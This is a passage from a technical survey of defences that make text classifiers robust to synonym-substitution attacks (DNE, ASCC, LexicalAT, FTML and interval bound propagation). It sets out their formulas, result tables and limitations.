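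In the earlier example of "superb" and "splendid", setting both parameters to 1 puts the vector for "superb" somewhere between 0.6 and 1.6 each time the word occurs in training. To label all of these positive and "awful" at 0.2 negative, the classifier has to put its boundary between 0.2 and 0.6, where neither synonym can cross it.

Training on blends made a large difference in practice, even though an attacker can only insert real words, which aren't in the middle of the hull. If the classifier's score depended linearly on each word's vector, a blend's score would be the same weighted average of the synonyms' scores, so no blend could be worse than the worst synonym. That guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, which aren't linear. In one experiment on IMDB, Zhou and colleagues compared starting the training search from random real words with starting it from blends whose weights were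 sampled evenly. The blends raised accuracy from 54.6% to 78.2% under the genetic attack and from 75.8% to 79.8% under PWWS, but lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 82.4%.

DNE has four more components:

- **A larger hull.** At test time the program blends each word with its synonyms again, but if an attacker has replaced "superb" with "splendid", it uses the synonyms of "splendid". Some of these may not be synonyms of "superb". The training hull therefore includes synonyms of synonyms, with $\alpha_j$ at 0.5 for these and 1 for direct synonyms.
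- **A search for bad blends.** From a random blend, the program takes several steps that lower the probability of the true label $y$, and trains the classifier on the points it passes through. The steps change $\eta = \log \beta$, and a softmax, $\beta_j = e^{\eta_j} / \sum_k e^{\eta_k}$, turns the result back into weights, so the search never leaves the hull.
- **Shared updates.** Training adjusts every vector in a blend in proportion to its weight.
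- **A vote.** At test time the classifier labels 16 random blends of the text, and the program averages the outputs, giving more weight to confident ones.

The search step is essentially

$$\eta \leftarrow \eta - \epsilon \, \nabla_\eta \log p(y \mid \tilde{x})$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the blended text and $\epsilon$ the step size. The published formula subtracts the length of the gradient instead. That would lower every $\eta_j$ by the same amount and leave the weights unchanged, so the program presumably follows the gradient's direction.

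Shared updates address the problem of rare synonyms, whose vectors ordinary training leaves behind. If $J$ is the training error, a blend gives each synonym the gradient

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v(x_j)} = \beta_j \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial \nu(x_i)}$$

When both parameters are 1, "superb" and "splendid" each receive half the adjustment on average. Training can still move the whole group, but the words tend to move together.

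Zhou and colleagues tested DNE on IMDB, AG News and SNLI (sentence pairs for natural language inference), and attacked 1,000 texts from each. The bag-of-words models average or add up word vectors, and the attention model compares the words of the two sentences. "Box training" is again the certified method of Jia and colleagues. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Texts | Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, DNE | PWWS, undefended | PWWS, DNE | Genetic, undefended | Genetic, box training | Genetic, DNE |
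|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Bag of words | 90.2 | 84.5 | 1.1 | 81.1 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 79.0 |
| IMDB | CNN | 89.9 | 84.4 | 2.6 | 79.6 | 0.1 | 70.9 | 77.8 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.6 | 87.5 | 2.5 | 84.0 | 0.2 | 64.3 | 82.8 |
| AG News | Bag of words | 90.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 89.1 | 25.7 | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| AG News | CNN | 91.5 | 91.3 | 35.3 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 82.7 | 89.1 |
| AG News | LSTM | 92.2 | 92.0 | 48.8 | 91.2 | 11.9 | 77.9 | 89.4 |
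| SNLI | Bag of words | 80.9 | 79.8 | 24.4 | 76.3 | 8.3 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| SNLI | Attention | 81.2 | 80.2 | 23.1 | 77.4 | 8.1 | 70.5 | 74.6 |
| SNLI | BERT | 90.5 | 90.1 | 42.6 | 71.5 | 19.9 | – | 62.7 |

DNE had higher robust accuracy than box training in every comparison under the genetic attack, though only by half a point for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. It does not prove robustness for any individual text. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 to 5.7 points on IMDB and by at most 1.1 points elsewhere. The defender trained on the genetic attack's synonym sets, so these results apply to a defender who knows the attacker's list.

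BERT gained less than the simpler models. On SNLI, a baseline that replaces every word with a random real synonym and votes over 16 versions scored 72.7% under PWWS, slightly better than DNE, but 27.0% under the genetic attack.

Zhou and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time from a CNN trained on IMDB to see which mattered. The first row below gives the full method's accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

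| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Without synonyms of synonyms | −0.1 | −14.2 | −45.0 |
| Without the search for bad blends | +1.6 | −7.8 | −34.6 |
| Without shared updates | 0.0 | −4.2 | −12.8 |
| Without the vote | −0.4 | −1.8 | −9.4 |

Accuracy under the genetic attack was only 17.0% with random blending but without the larger hull or the search. The large drop without synonyms of synonyms fits the reason for including them. Without them, the test-time blends around an inserted word can fall outside the region the classifier trained on. Shared updates, which most directly keep synonyms together in the embedding, contributed less, adding 12.8 points under the same attack.

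The results depend on the settings. Under the genetic attack, the LSTM on IMDB reached 77.2% in the 2020 version and 82.8% in the published paper. The random-synonym baseline rose much more, from 8.1% to 35.5%.

### Searching for the worst blend

In Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), Dong and colleagues search the same kind of hull, but look for one worst blend per text and prefer blends close to a real word. They chose the convex hull because it is the smallest region without dents or gaps that contains all the synonyms. A larger region makes the classifier train on blends that no substitution resembles. When they projected GloVe vectors onto a plane, the hull covered on average 29.2% of the area of the smallest upright rectangle around the same words, and 8.4% of the area of the smallest circle.

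For a word $x_i$ with possible substitutes $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{iT}$, including itself, a blend is

$$\hat{v}(x_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_{ij} \, v(s_{ij}), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{u_{ik}}}$$

The numbers $u_{ij}$ can take any value, and the weights still add up to 1. For a text of $L$ words, training then solves

$$\min_{\theta, \phi} \; \mathbb{E} \left[ \max_{u} \; -\log p(y \mid v(x)) + \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid v(x)) \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid \hat{v}(x))\big) - \frac{\mu}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} H(w_i) \right]$$

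where $\phi$ is the embedding table, $\theta$ is the rest of the network, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the training texts. The first term is the ordinary error on the unaltered text. The KL term measures how far the label probabilities for the blended text differ from those for the original, and is zero if they match. The search takes ten steps to make this difference large, and training then adjusts the network and the embedding to make it small.

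The last term, the sparsity penalty, uses the entropy of the weights, $H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$, which is zero if one word has all the weight and about 1.6 if five words share it equally. Subtracting this entropy steers the search towards real words. Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4 and $\mu$ to 10.

They tested 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs, again with the attacker's synonym sets. A language model ruled out substitutes that didn't fit the context, except possibly in the BERT test. This filter makes the genetic attack weaker than in the DNE table. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

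| Texts | Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, ASCC | Genetic, undefended | Genetic, box training | Genetic, ASCC | PWWS, undefended | PWWS, ASCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | LSTM | 88.5 | 82.5 | 1.0 | 64.7 | 79.0 | 0.2 | 77.1 |
| IMDB | CNN | 87.2 | 81.7 | 7.0 | 75.0 | 78.2 | 11.3 | 76.2 |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.2 | 77.5 | 16.4 | – | 70.2 | – | – |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 80.1 | 77.2 | 28.8 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 15.4 | 75.1 |
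| SNLI | Attention | 82.6 | 76.3 | 30.2 | 73.7 | 74.5 | 9.0 | 72.8 |

ASCC clearly beat box training on IMDB, but on SNLI its lead under the genetic attack was only about a point. It also lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 14.7 points, which would be a large loss for most uses. Without the language model's filter, ASCC's LSTM on IMDB scored 76.7% under the genetic attack, compared with DNE's 82.8% in Zhou and colleagues' tests. DNE also had higher clean accuracy, but it runs the classifier 16 times per text. Neither team tested the other's method.

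The sparsity penalty mattered most under PWWS. For the CNN on IMDB, it raised accuracy from 61.6% to 75.7% under PWWS, but only from 75.1% to 78.2% under the genetic attack. Raising $\mu$ to 15 increased accuracy further under PWWS but reduced it under the genetic attack. On SNLI, the penalty added at most three points. The 2020 version of DNE shows a similar trade-off. Lowering the direct synonyms' $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1, which concentrates the weight on fewer words, raised accuracy from 78.6% to 82.2% under PWWS but lowered it from 78.2% to 76.4% under the genetic attack.

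Dong and colleagues also tested merging each whole chain of synonyms into a single code, instead of cutting some chains as SEM does. On IMDB, accuracy was 71.3% both with and without the genetic attack, since no swap on the list can change the encoded text. The LSTM with ASCC was more accurate, at 79.0% under the attack and 82.5% without it, because merging whole chains discards so much information.

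### Moving robust vectors to another classifier

The embedding alone can preserve most of the robustness gained from ASCC training. In the transfer experiment mentioned earlier, Dong and colleagues froze the ASCC vectors and trained the rest of an ordinary LSTM normally. It reached 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 79.0% for full ASCC training. Its clean accuracy was 84.1%, compared with 88.5% with GloVe vectors.

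The benefit also carried over to a different type of network. A CNN with frozen vectors from the LSTM scored 71.9% under the genetic attack, compared with 8.6% with GloVe. But its clean accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 84.2% when the vectors came from another CNN, so the embedding had partly adapted to the network that produced it.

Ordinary training of the later layers evidently didn't magnify the remaining distances enough to undo the defence. Dong and colleagues credit the way ASCC updates all of a word's substitutes together. An older method that adds noise within a fixed radius of each vector doesn't do this, and an LSTM trained with it scored only 20.1% under the genetic attack. Dong and colleagues didn't publish the distances between synonyms before and after training, so it is unclear whether the vectors moved closer together or moved apart only in directions that have little effect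 on a classifier.

### Altering texts instead of vectors

A defender can also use a lexical graph to rewrite training texts without blending any vectors. In *LexicalAT* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), a small network called the generator chooses an action for every word. It can leave the word alone or replace it with a WordNet synonym, a broader word, a narrower word, or a "neighbour" that shares the same broader word, as "fox" and "wolf" do. If $x'$ is the altered text, the generator's reward is

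$$r = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x')$$

so it learns to make changes that lower the probability of the true label. The classifier trains on both the altered and the original texts while the generator continues to adapt. Each altered text contains only one choice per word, so training adjusts that word's vector without directly moving its synonyms.

LexicalAT raised clean accuracy by 0.1 to 1.5 points in all 12 comparisons, which covered three types of classifier and four sentiment datasets. On film-review sentences altered by a generator, an LSTM's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 76.4%. This was a mild test, because the undefended model still labelled most of the altered sentences correctly, and Xu and colleagues didn't try PWWS or the genetic attack.

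Neighbours were more useful replacements than synonyms. Averaged over three datasets, removing neighbours lowered the LSTM's clean accuracy from 66.2% to 65.4%, while removing synonyms left it almost unchanged. But a neighbour can change the meaning more than a synonym does, and some replacements were ungrammatical, such as "most fail" for "most disappointing". Xu and colleagues advise leaving out any relation that is likely to change the labels in a particular dataset.

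## Training embeddings with a triplet loss, 2022

Yang and colleagues' method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), makes the distance between synonyms part of the training objective. It adds a penalty that grows when a word's vector is far from those of its synonyms or close to those of unrelated words. DNE and ASCC affect the distance between synonyms only indirectly, by training the classifier on blends of their vectors. FTML applies its penalty throughout training, so learning the task can't gradually pull synonyms apart, as it can when a defender fits the embedding first and trains the classifier afterwards.

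### From whole texts to single words

A triplet loss compares an example, called the anchor, with a positive example that should be close to it and a negative one that should be far away. Yang and colleagues start with whole texts. The anchor is a text $x$, the positive example is a version $x'$ with synonyms swapped in, and the negative example is some other text $\tilde{x}$ from the dataset. If $d$ is the distance between the texts' vectors, the loss is

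$$\max\{d(x, x') - d(x, \tilde{x}) + \alpha,\ 0\}$$

The loss reaches zero once the distance from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ exceeds the distance from $x$ to $x'$ by at least the margin $\alpha$. Training with this loss is difficult because a text has exponentially many versions $x'$, and a defender would have to search through them at every training step.

FTML applies the same idea to single words. If every word is close to its synonyms, every text is close to all its altered versions, so there is no need to search for the bad ones. For a word $w$ with synonym set $S(w)$, and a set $N$ of words drawn at random from the dictionary, the loss is

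$$\mathcal{L}_{tr}(w) = \frac{1}{|S(w)|} \sum_{w' \in S(w)} d(w, w') \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{\tilde{w} \in N} \min\big(d(w, \tilde{w}),\, \alpha\big) \;+\; \alpha$$

Here $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two vectors in the classifier's own embedding table. The first term is the average distance from $w$ to its synonyms, and lowering it pulls them together. The second term subtracts the average distance to the random words, with each distance capped at $\alpha$, so training pushes those words away only until they are $\alpha$ from $w$. Without the cap, training could keep lowering the loss by spreading out the whole vocabulary, even while synonyms drifted apart. The last $\alpha$ is a constant that doesn't affect training. It makes the lowest possible loss zero, which requires all the synonyms to coincide with $w$ and all the sampled words to be at least $\alpha$ away.

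Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 times the average distance between words before training, which is about 6.0 for GloVe vectors and 1.0 for BERT's. They sample eight random words, the maximum size of a synonym set.

For a text of $n$ words with the label $y$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_{tr}(w_i)$$

The first part is the ordinary classification error, and $\beta$, normally 1, sets the weight of the penalty. An average IMDB review has 262 words and requires at most 16 distances per word, or about 4,200 in total, which takes very little computation compared with running an attack.

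The penalty also updates the vectors of rare synonyms, which ordinary training seldom changes. Each time "superb" occurs in a training text, the loss includes the distance between "superb" and "splendid", so training moves both vectors, even if "splendid" never appears in the training texts.

### The loss in numbers

Take "superb" at 1.6, "splendid" at 0.6 and "awful" at 0.2 again. The three distances are 1.0, 1.4 and 0.4, with an average of 0.93, so $\alpha$ is 0.65. Suppose the random sample for each of the two synonyms consists of "awful" alone. Then

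$$\mathcal{L}_{tr}(\text{superb}) = 1.0 - \min(1.4,\ 0.65) + 0.65 = 1.0$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{tr}(\text{splendid}) = 1.0 - \min(0.4,\ 0.65) + 0.65 = 1.25$$

"Awful" is farther from "superb" than the cap, so only the pull towards "splendid" moves "superb". "Splendid" is too close to "awful", so the pull and the push both move it upwards. If "awful" stays at 0.2, both losses reach zero once the two synonyms meet at 0.85 or higher. A classifier with its boundary halfway between them and "awful" then labels both correctly.

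The ordinary triplet loss would have stopped sooner. For "superb", it starts at $1.0 - 1.4 + 0.65 = 0.25$ and reaches zero when "splendid" is still 0.75 away. FTML caps only the push, so the pull continues until the synonyms coincide.

Retrofitting also stops early, leaving an isolated pair of synonyms at a third of their original distance. FTML has no term that keeps words near their original vectors, and because it penalises the distance itself instead of its square, it pulls synonyms together as strongly at a distance of 0.01 as at 1.0.

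### Where the synonyms come from

FTML takes $S(w)$ from counter-fitted GloVe vectors, with the usual limits of eight words and a distance of 0.5, so the lexical graphs PPDB and WordNet affect the sets only through those vectors. The classifier's embeddings start as ordinary GloVe or BERT vectors, and the penalty rearranges them to match the sets.

FTML can also inherit mistakes from the counter-fitted embeddings. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* lists "circa", "days" and "pour" among the counter-fitted candidates for "on". FTML would merge "on" with any of these that fell within its two limits.

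FTML also uses information about antonyms only indirectly. Counter-fitting pushes listed antonyms apart, whereas FTML pushes random words apart. With a dictionary of 50,000 words, a sample of eight would include a particular antonym about once in 6,250 draws. The classification error is therefore mostly what keeps "superb" away from "awful", although counter-fitting helps because it has already kept most antonyms out of $S(w)$.

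### Accuracy under four attacks

Yang and colleagues tested FTML on IMDB (25,000 training texts), Yahoo! Answers (1.4 million) and Yelp-5 (640,000), a set of reviews with five possible ratings. The classifiers were a CNN, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT. The attacks were the genetic attack, PWWS, the particle swarm attack and the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, which uses only the predicted label. Each attack ran directly against the defended model on 1,000 random test texts, so a robust accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.5 points.

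They also retested four earlier defences under the same conditions: SEM, ASCC, the certified "box training" of Jia and colleagues, and the 2021 method of Wang, Yang and others, called "attack training" here, which uses gradients to generate altered texts quickly during training. The last two were not available for BERT, because box training's proof method gives bounds that are too loose for it and no one had extended attack training to it.

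The table gives accuracy in per cent. The figures under attack are the lowest that each model scored under any of the four attacks.

| Texts | Classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, FTML | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, box training | Attacked, attack training | Attacked, SEM | Attacked, ASCC | Attacked, FTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | CNN | 89.7 | 88.1 | 0.6 | 75.9 | 63.6 | 61.5 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
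| IMDB | LSTM | 89.1 | 87.2 | 0.2 | 67.5 | 72.2 | 61.9 | 74.2 | 78.8 |
| IMDB | BERT | 92.4 | 91.3 | 1.9 | – | – | 69.2 | 63.1 | 80.0 |
| Yelp-5 | CNN | 62.7 | 59.9 | 0.8 | 47.6 | 50.0 | 32.4 | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Yelp-5 | LSTM | 64.8 | 61.9 | 0.4 | 40.2 | 46.9 | 33.7 | 48.5 | 57.5 |
| Yelp-5 | BERT | 65.7 | 63.0 | 0.7 | – | – | 36.9 | 49.5 | 55.0 |
| Yahoo! | CNN | 72.6 | 69.4 | 4.9 | 54.8 | 62.5 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 64.9 |
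| Yahoo! | LSTM | 74.7 | 71.4 | 6.5 | 47.0 | 60.3 | 55.4 | 61.7 | 67.8 |
| Yahoo! | BERT | 77.0 | 74.8 | 7.3 | – | – | 61.9 | 66.4 | 70.0 |

With FTML, the CNN on IMDB kept 81.1% accuracy under the PWWS attack, compared with 62.2% with SEM and 0.6% without a defence. Counting each attack separately, FTML came first in 35 of 36 comparisons and trailed attack training by 0.1 points in the other. Its lead over the next-best method was sometimes small, such as 0.2 points for the LSTM on IMDB under the label-only attack.

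FTML lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 to 3.3 points and SEM by 1.4 to 2.9, so FTML's advantage over SEM is almost entirely in robustness, where it leads by 8 to 24 points in the table. ASCC lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 to 11.1 points and box training by 8.0 to 22.2. On Yahoo! Answers, attack training lowered clean accuracy the least, by only 0.1 points for the CNN.

The four attacks did almost equal damage to FTML's models. Under each attack, the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers scored 67.8% or 67.9%, and BERT scored 70.0%. Attacks that follow the classifier's scores can stall, as happened with SEM, but the label-only attack doesn't need them and found about as many errors on these texts. This suggests that few damaging swaps remained, although only an exhaustive check or a proof could confirm it.

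### How fair the comparison is

The retests broadly agree with earlier results for ASCC and box training. Dong and colleagues reported 79.0% for their LSTM with ASCC on IMDB under the genetic attack, and the retest gave 76.8%. For the LSTM with box training, the earlier figure was 64.7% and the retest gave 67.8%.

On IMDB, SEM's bidirectional LSTM scored 61.9% under PWWS in the retest, down from 76.1% in SEM's own tests. The attacker had eight candidates per word in the retest instead of four, but that can't have mattered equally on every dataset, because on Yahoo! Answers the same kind of model scored 57.2% in SEM's tests and 57.0% in the retest.

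The comparison omits DNE, which had some of the best earlier results. Zhou and colleagues reported 84.0% under PWWS for their LSTM on IMDB, five points above FTML's 79.0%, with almost the same clean accuracy. For the CNN, FTML was 1.5 points ahead under attack and 3.7 on clean text. The models and attack settings differed, and DNE classifies 16 blended copies of every text, so these figures don't establish which method is more robust, and the claim that FTML was the strongest defence of its time remains unproven.

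Later researchers reused the retests but omitted FTML. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, give exactly the same figures for the undefended models and the four older defences on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. Their method limits how strongly a network reacts to changes in its input, and they report gains of up to 8.8 points over the best of those baselines. On IMDB, their CNN scored 76.3% under PWWS and 76.6% under the genetic attack, each about five points below FTML. It did better than FTML under the particle swarm attack (84.3% against 81.1%) and on clean text (90.2% against 88.1%). *S-GBT* (2026) also omits FTML, comparing its method with the same four older defences and with Bouri and Saoud's.

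### Training time

The table gives minutes per epoch, or pass through the training set, on Yahoo! Answers, the largest of the three datasets.

| Defence | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 13 | 371 |
| SEM | 9 | 16 | 371 |
| FTML | 22 | 29 | 384 |
| ASCC | 55 | 125 | 2,523 |
| Box training | 26 | 953 | – |
| Attack training | 444 | 573 | – |

FTML adds 3.5% to BERT's training time on this dataset and 9% on IMDB. It more than doubles the time for the CNN and LSTM, because the distance calculations are a larger share of the work when the network is small. Yang and colleagues trained for five epochs here, so BERT took about 32 hours with FTML. Five epochs of ASCC would take almost nine days. On IMDB they trained for 20 epochs, which took BERT about four hours. After training, FTML doesn't slow classification, apart from any effect of BERT's larger vocabulary.

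### Robustness in the vectors alone

To check that the robustness comes from the vectors, Yang and colleagues froze the embedding tables from models trained with FTML on IMDB and trained new classifiers on top in the ordinary way, with no objective that rewarded robustness.

| Classifier | Frozen vectors | Clean | PWWS | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | GloVe | 89.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| CNN | FTML, from a CNN | 87.3 | 79.9 | 80.0 |
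| CNN | FTML, from an LSTM | 87.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| LSTM | GloVe | 89.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| LSTM | FTML, from a CNN | 87.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| LSTM | FTML, from an LSTM | 87.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| BERT | Original BERT | 92.5 | 22.0 | 8.2 |
| BERT | FTML, from BERT | 90.3 | 79.7 | 79.0 |

Changing only the vectors raised the CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 0.9% to 79.9%, close to the 81.1% it reached with full FTML training. The LSTM did slightly better with frozen vectors than with full training, but the difference is within the margin of error. As with ASCC's vectors, ordinary training of the later layers didn't undo the defence.

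Moving FTML's vectors between the CNN and the LSTM also caused almost no loss of accuracy, whereas moving ASCC's had reduced clean accuracy. FTML's penalty depends only on distances between vectors in the embedding table, so training is less likely to fit the vectors to one kind of network.

The experiment suggests that fitting an embedding to lexical knowledge is nearly enough to make a classifier robust against an attacker with the same synonym list. However, FTML learned the vectors while also learning to classify IMDB reviews, and all the new classifiers had that same task, so it is unclear whether vectors learned from film reviews would protect a classifier of news articles.

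### The cap and the weight

The cap $\alpha$ has the larger effect on clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues varied it from zero to 1.2 times the original average distance, using CNNs on all three datasets. Clean accuracy was lowest at zero, where the loss no longer pushes non-synonyms apart and is just the average distance between synonyms. They attribute this to words with several meanings, which pull unrelated groups of synonyms together.

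If the loss does not push non-synonyms apart, the penalty falls to zero only when a whole chain of synonyms, such as the earlier one from "considerable" to "solid", has merged. If the cap is positive, the loss pushes "considerable" and "solid" apart whenever "solid" appears in the random sample for "considerable", because it then counts as a non-synonym.

As $\alpha$ increased, clean accuracy rose considerably, while accuracy under PWWS rose at first and then declined. The decline probably occurred because pushing non-synonyms apart more strongly makes it harder to keep synonyms close. *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a similar loss and also found that clean accuracy dropped sharply as the cap approached zero. When the cap was high, the region around each word's synonyms grew and robustness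 fell.

The weight $\beta$ matters less. Yang and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000, and robust accuracy was stable from 1 upwards, with only a slight fall in clean accuracy. Even at 1, the penalty is probably the larger part of the objective at first, because distances between GloVe vectors are several units, while a two-class model that guesses evenly has a classification loss of about 0.69. Once synonyms have merged, increasing the weight has little further effect.

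### Other distances and another loss

FTML depends more heavily on how it measures distance. With Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in all coordinates, the CNN on IMDB scored 76.9% under PWWS, compared with 81.1% for Euclidean distance. With Chebyshev distance, which counts only the largest difference in any one coordinate, the CNN fell to 29.0%, the LSTM to 35.2% and BERT to 57.5%.

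Yang and colleagues explain that Chebyshev distance lets each training step correct only one coordinate per pair of words. If two GloVe vectors differ by 0.3 in each of their 300 coordinates, a step reduces one difference and leaves the other 299 unchanged. The Chebyshev models had the highest clean accuracy of the three versions, which is consistent with FTML having barely altered their vectors.

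They also replaced the triplet loss with a contrastive one, which compares the synonyms with the whole group of synonyms and random words:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ct}(w) = -\log \frac{\sum_{w' \in S(w)} e^{-d(w, w')/\tau}}{\sum_{\tilde{w} \in S(w) \cup N} e^{-\min(d(w, \tilde{w}),\, \alpha)/\tau}}$$

The loss falls as synonyms move closer to $w$ relative to the random words. The constant $\tau$ controls how much a given difference in distance affects the loss, and the CNN was most robust with a value of 20. Under PWWS, this version scored 78.6% with the CNN and 76.5% with the LSTM, each 2.5 points below FTML. With BERT, it scored 71.9% under PWWS, more than nine points below FTML, and 63.3% under the label-only attack, almost 20 points below.

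The choice of $\tau$ may explain BERT's larger loss. Suppose the contrastive loss compares a word with eight synonyms and eight randomly sampled words. If all 16 are equally far from the word, within the cap, the loss is 0.69. If the synonyms then merge with the word and the random words sit exactly at the cap, the loss falls to 0.55 for GloVe vectors, where the cap is about 6, but only to 0.67 for BERT, where the cap is about 1. Merging BERT's synonyms perfectly would improve the objective by less than 0.03, which the classification error could easily outweigh. Yang and colleagues tuned $\tau$ on the CNN and apparently kept the same value for BERT, so a smaller $\tau$ might have closed part of the gap.

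Even this weaker version was far more robust than an undefended model, and it outperformed the older defences on the CNN and LSTM under the PWWS attack. The benefit therefore seems to come more from controlling the distances than from the exact form of the loss.

### Whole words for BERT

BERT's embedding table has 30,522 entries, many of them fragments of words. A program called a tokenizer splits any word missing from the table into fragments that are in it, each with its own vector, so FTML can't measure the distance between "splendid" and a synonym that BERT receives as three fragments.

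Yang and colleagues therefore added whole words to the table before training, until it contained the 50,000 most frequent words in the dataset. Each new word started at the average of its fragments' vectors. Many common words were already present, so the table grew to only 59,734 entries. Each vector has 768 numbers, so the new words added about 22 million parameters. FTML does not change the vectors BERT adds for a word's position and for the sentence it belongs to.

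They repeated the experiment on IMDB with fewer whole words. The last column shows the accuracy of ordinary BERT models with the same enlarged tables and no defence.

| Whole words included | Entries in the table | PWWS, FTML | Clean, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 59,734 | 81.2% | 92.2% |
| 45,000 | 55,523 | 77.3% | 92.2% |
| 40,000 | 51,402 | 75.7% | 92.4% |
| 35,000 | 47,387 | 68.9% | 92.5% |
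| 30,000 | 43,549 | 64.7% | 92.4% |

Leaving out the rarest 20,000 words lowered robust accuracy by 16.5 points. Those words are unimportant for ordinary classification, as the last column shows, but an attacker can choose them freely, and words without their own vector are not pulled towards their synonyms. Going from 45,000 to 50,000 words still added 3.9 points, so a larger table might have helped further. The original BERT table with ordinary training scored 92.4% on clean text and 16.6% under PWWS, so even the smallest extension brought most of the improvement.

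FTML is less convenient for current language models because it depends on whole words, while nearly all of these models work with word fragments. A defender has to enlarge the embedding table and then train the model on the task, so they can't apply the method directly to an already trained classifier.

### The neighbours of "substantial"

Yang and colleagues illustrate the result with "substantial", which belongs to two synonym groups. After training, its average distance to the words in the first group was 0.0004, compared with 3.85 for the second group and 6.69 for a third group with unrelated meanings.

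At a distance of 0.0004, the words in the first group have nearly merged. If an attacker replaced every word in a 262-word review with a synonym that close, the distances would add up to about 0.1. Replacing "substantial" with a word in the second group moves the input more than 35 times as far as all those replacements combined. Within the first group, FTML therefore does nearly the same thing as SEM, and an attacker limited to such words has almost nothing to exploit.

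Yang and colleagues present the second group's distance of 3.85 as an advantage over SEM, which would lose this link altogether. It is an advantage, since the unrelated words are farther away, at 6.69. But 3.85 is 58% of that distance, and a robust classifier needs synonyms to be less than half as far apart as words it has to separate. This is only a rough check, because unrelated words don't necessarily have opposite labels. It suggests that words with several meanings are still a weak point and may account for some of the remaining errors.

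The loss itself may favour such a lopsided result. Suppose a word has three synonyms fixed at position 0 and two fixed at position 1. If the word is at a position $x$ between them, its distances to the synonyms add up to $3x + 2(1 - x) = 2 + x$, which is lowest at $x = 0$, the position of the larger group. Squared distances would put the word at 0.4. A penalty on plain distances therefore moves a word with two meanings all the way to its larger group of synonyms and leaves the smaller group at a distance.

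These figures are for one word, "substantial". Yang and colleagues don't report the average distance between synonyms across the vocabulary, which would show how typical that word is.

### The attacker's list

In all these tests, the attacker chose from the same sets that FTML had pulled together. Yang and colleagues define an attack as replacing each word $w$ only with members of $S(w)$, and they kept the limits of eight words and a distance of 0.5 in every experiment. They used the search procedures from PWWS and the particle swarm attack, but not the attacks' usual WordNet and HowNet substitutes. The CNN's 81.1% accuracy with PWWS's search therefore doesn't measure its accuracy under the original PWWS attack, whose synonyms hardly overlap with counter-fitted ones, as *SemRoDe* showed.

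Using the same synonym list for everyone makes the comparison between defences fair, since SEM, ASCC and box training also rely on it, but the results are less informative about an attacker who uses a different thesaurus. Two of FTML's three authors later raised this objection in *Synonym-unaware Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2025), which lists FTML among the methods that depend on knowing the attacker's synonyms and calls that assumption "often unrealistic".

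FTML may increase the danger from synonyms outside its list. The loss treats every word missing from $S(w)$ as a non-synonym of $w$, including real synonyms. If GloVe places two unlisted synonyms at a distance of 4 and one appears in the other's random sample, the loss pushes them towards a distance of 6. Any given pair is rarely sampled together, but nothing pulls the two words closer together unless they share a listed synonym.

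## Embeddings shaped for provable robustness, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, Jia and colleagues at Stanford and Po-Sen Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*) trained classifiers whose answers they could prove correct under every substitution from a given list. Both teams used interval bound propagation, the method behind the "box training" in the earlier tables. The proof gets easier as synonyms move closer together, and a later method, EIBC, fits the embedding to bring them closer.

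### A box around the synonyms

For each word $w$ of a text, the program looks up the vectors of $w$ and all its synonyms, and records the smallest and largest value in each coordinate $j$:

$$l_j = \min_{w' \in S(w) \cup \{w\}} v(w')_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w' \in S(w) \cup \{w\}} v(w')_j$$

These limits describe a box that contains every vector the attacker can put in that position. The program then works out how far each number in the next layer can vary. If the layer computes $a \cdot x + b$, the result lies between $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$, where

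$$\mu = a \cdot \frac{l + u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a| \cdot \frac{u - l}{2}$$

and $|a|$ is the list of weights without their minus signs. Most networks then apply a function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the program simply applies it to both ends of the range.

Repeating these steps through the whole network gives a range for each class's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest for every other class, no allowed substitution can change the label. The whole check takes about as long as running the classifier twice, even for a review with $10^{31}$ variants.

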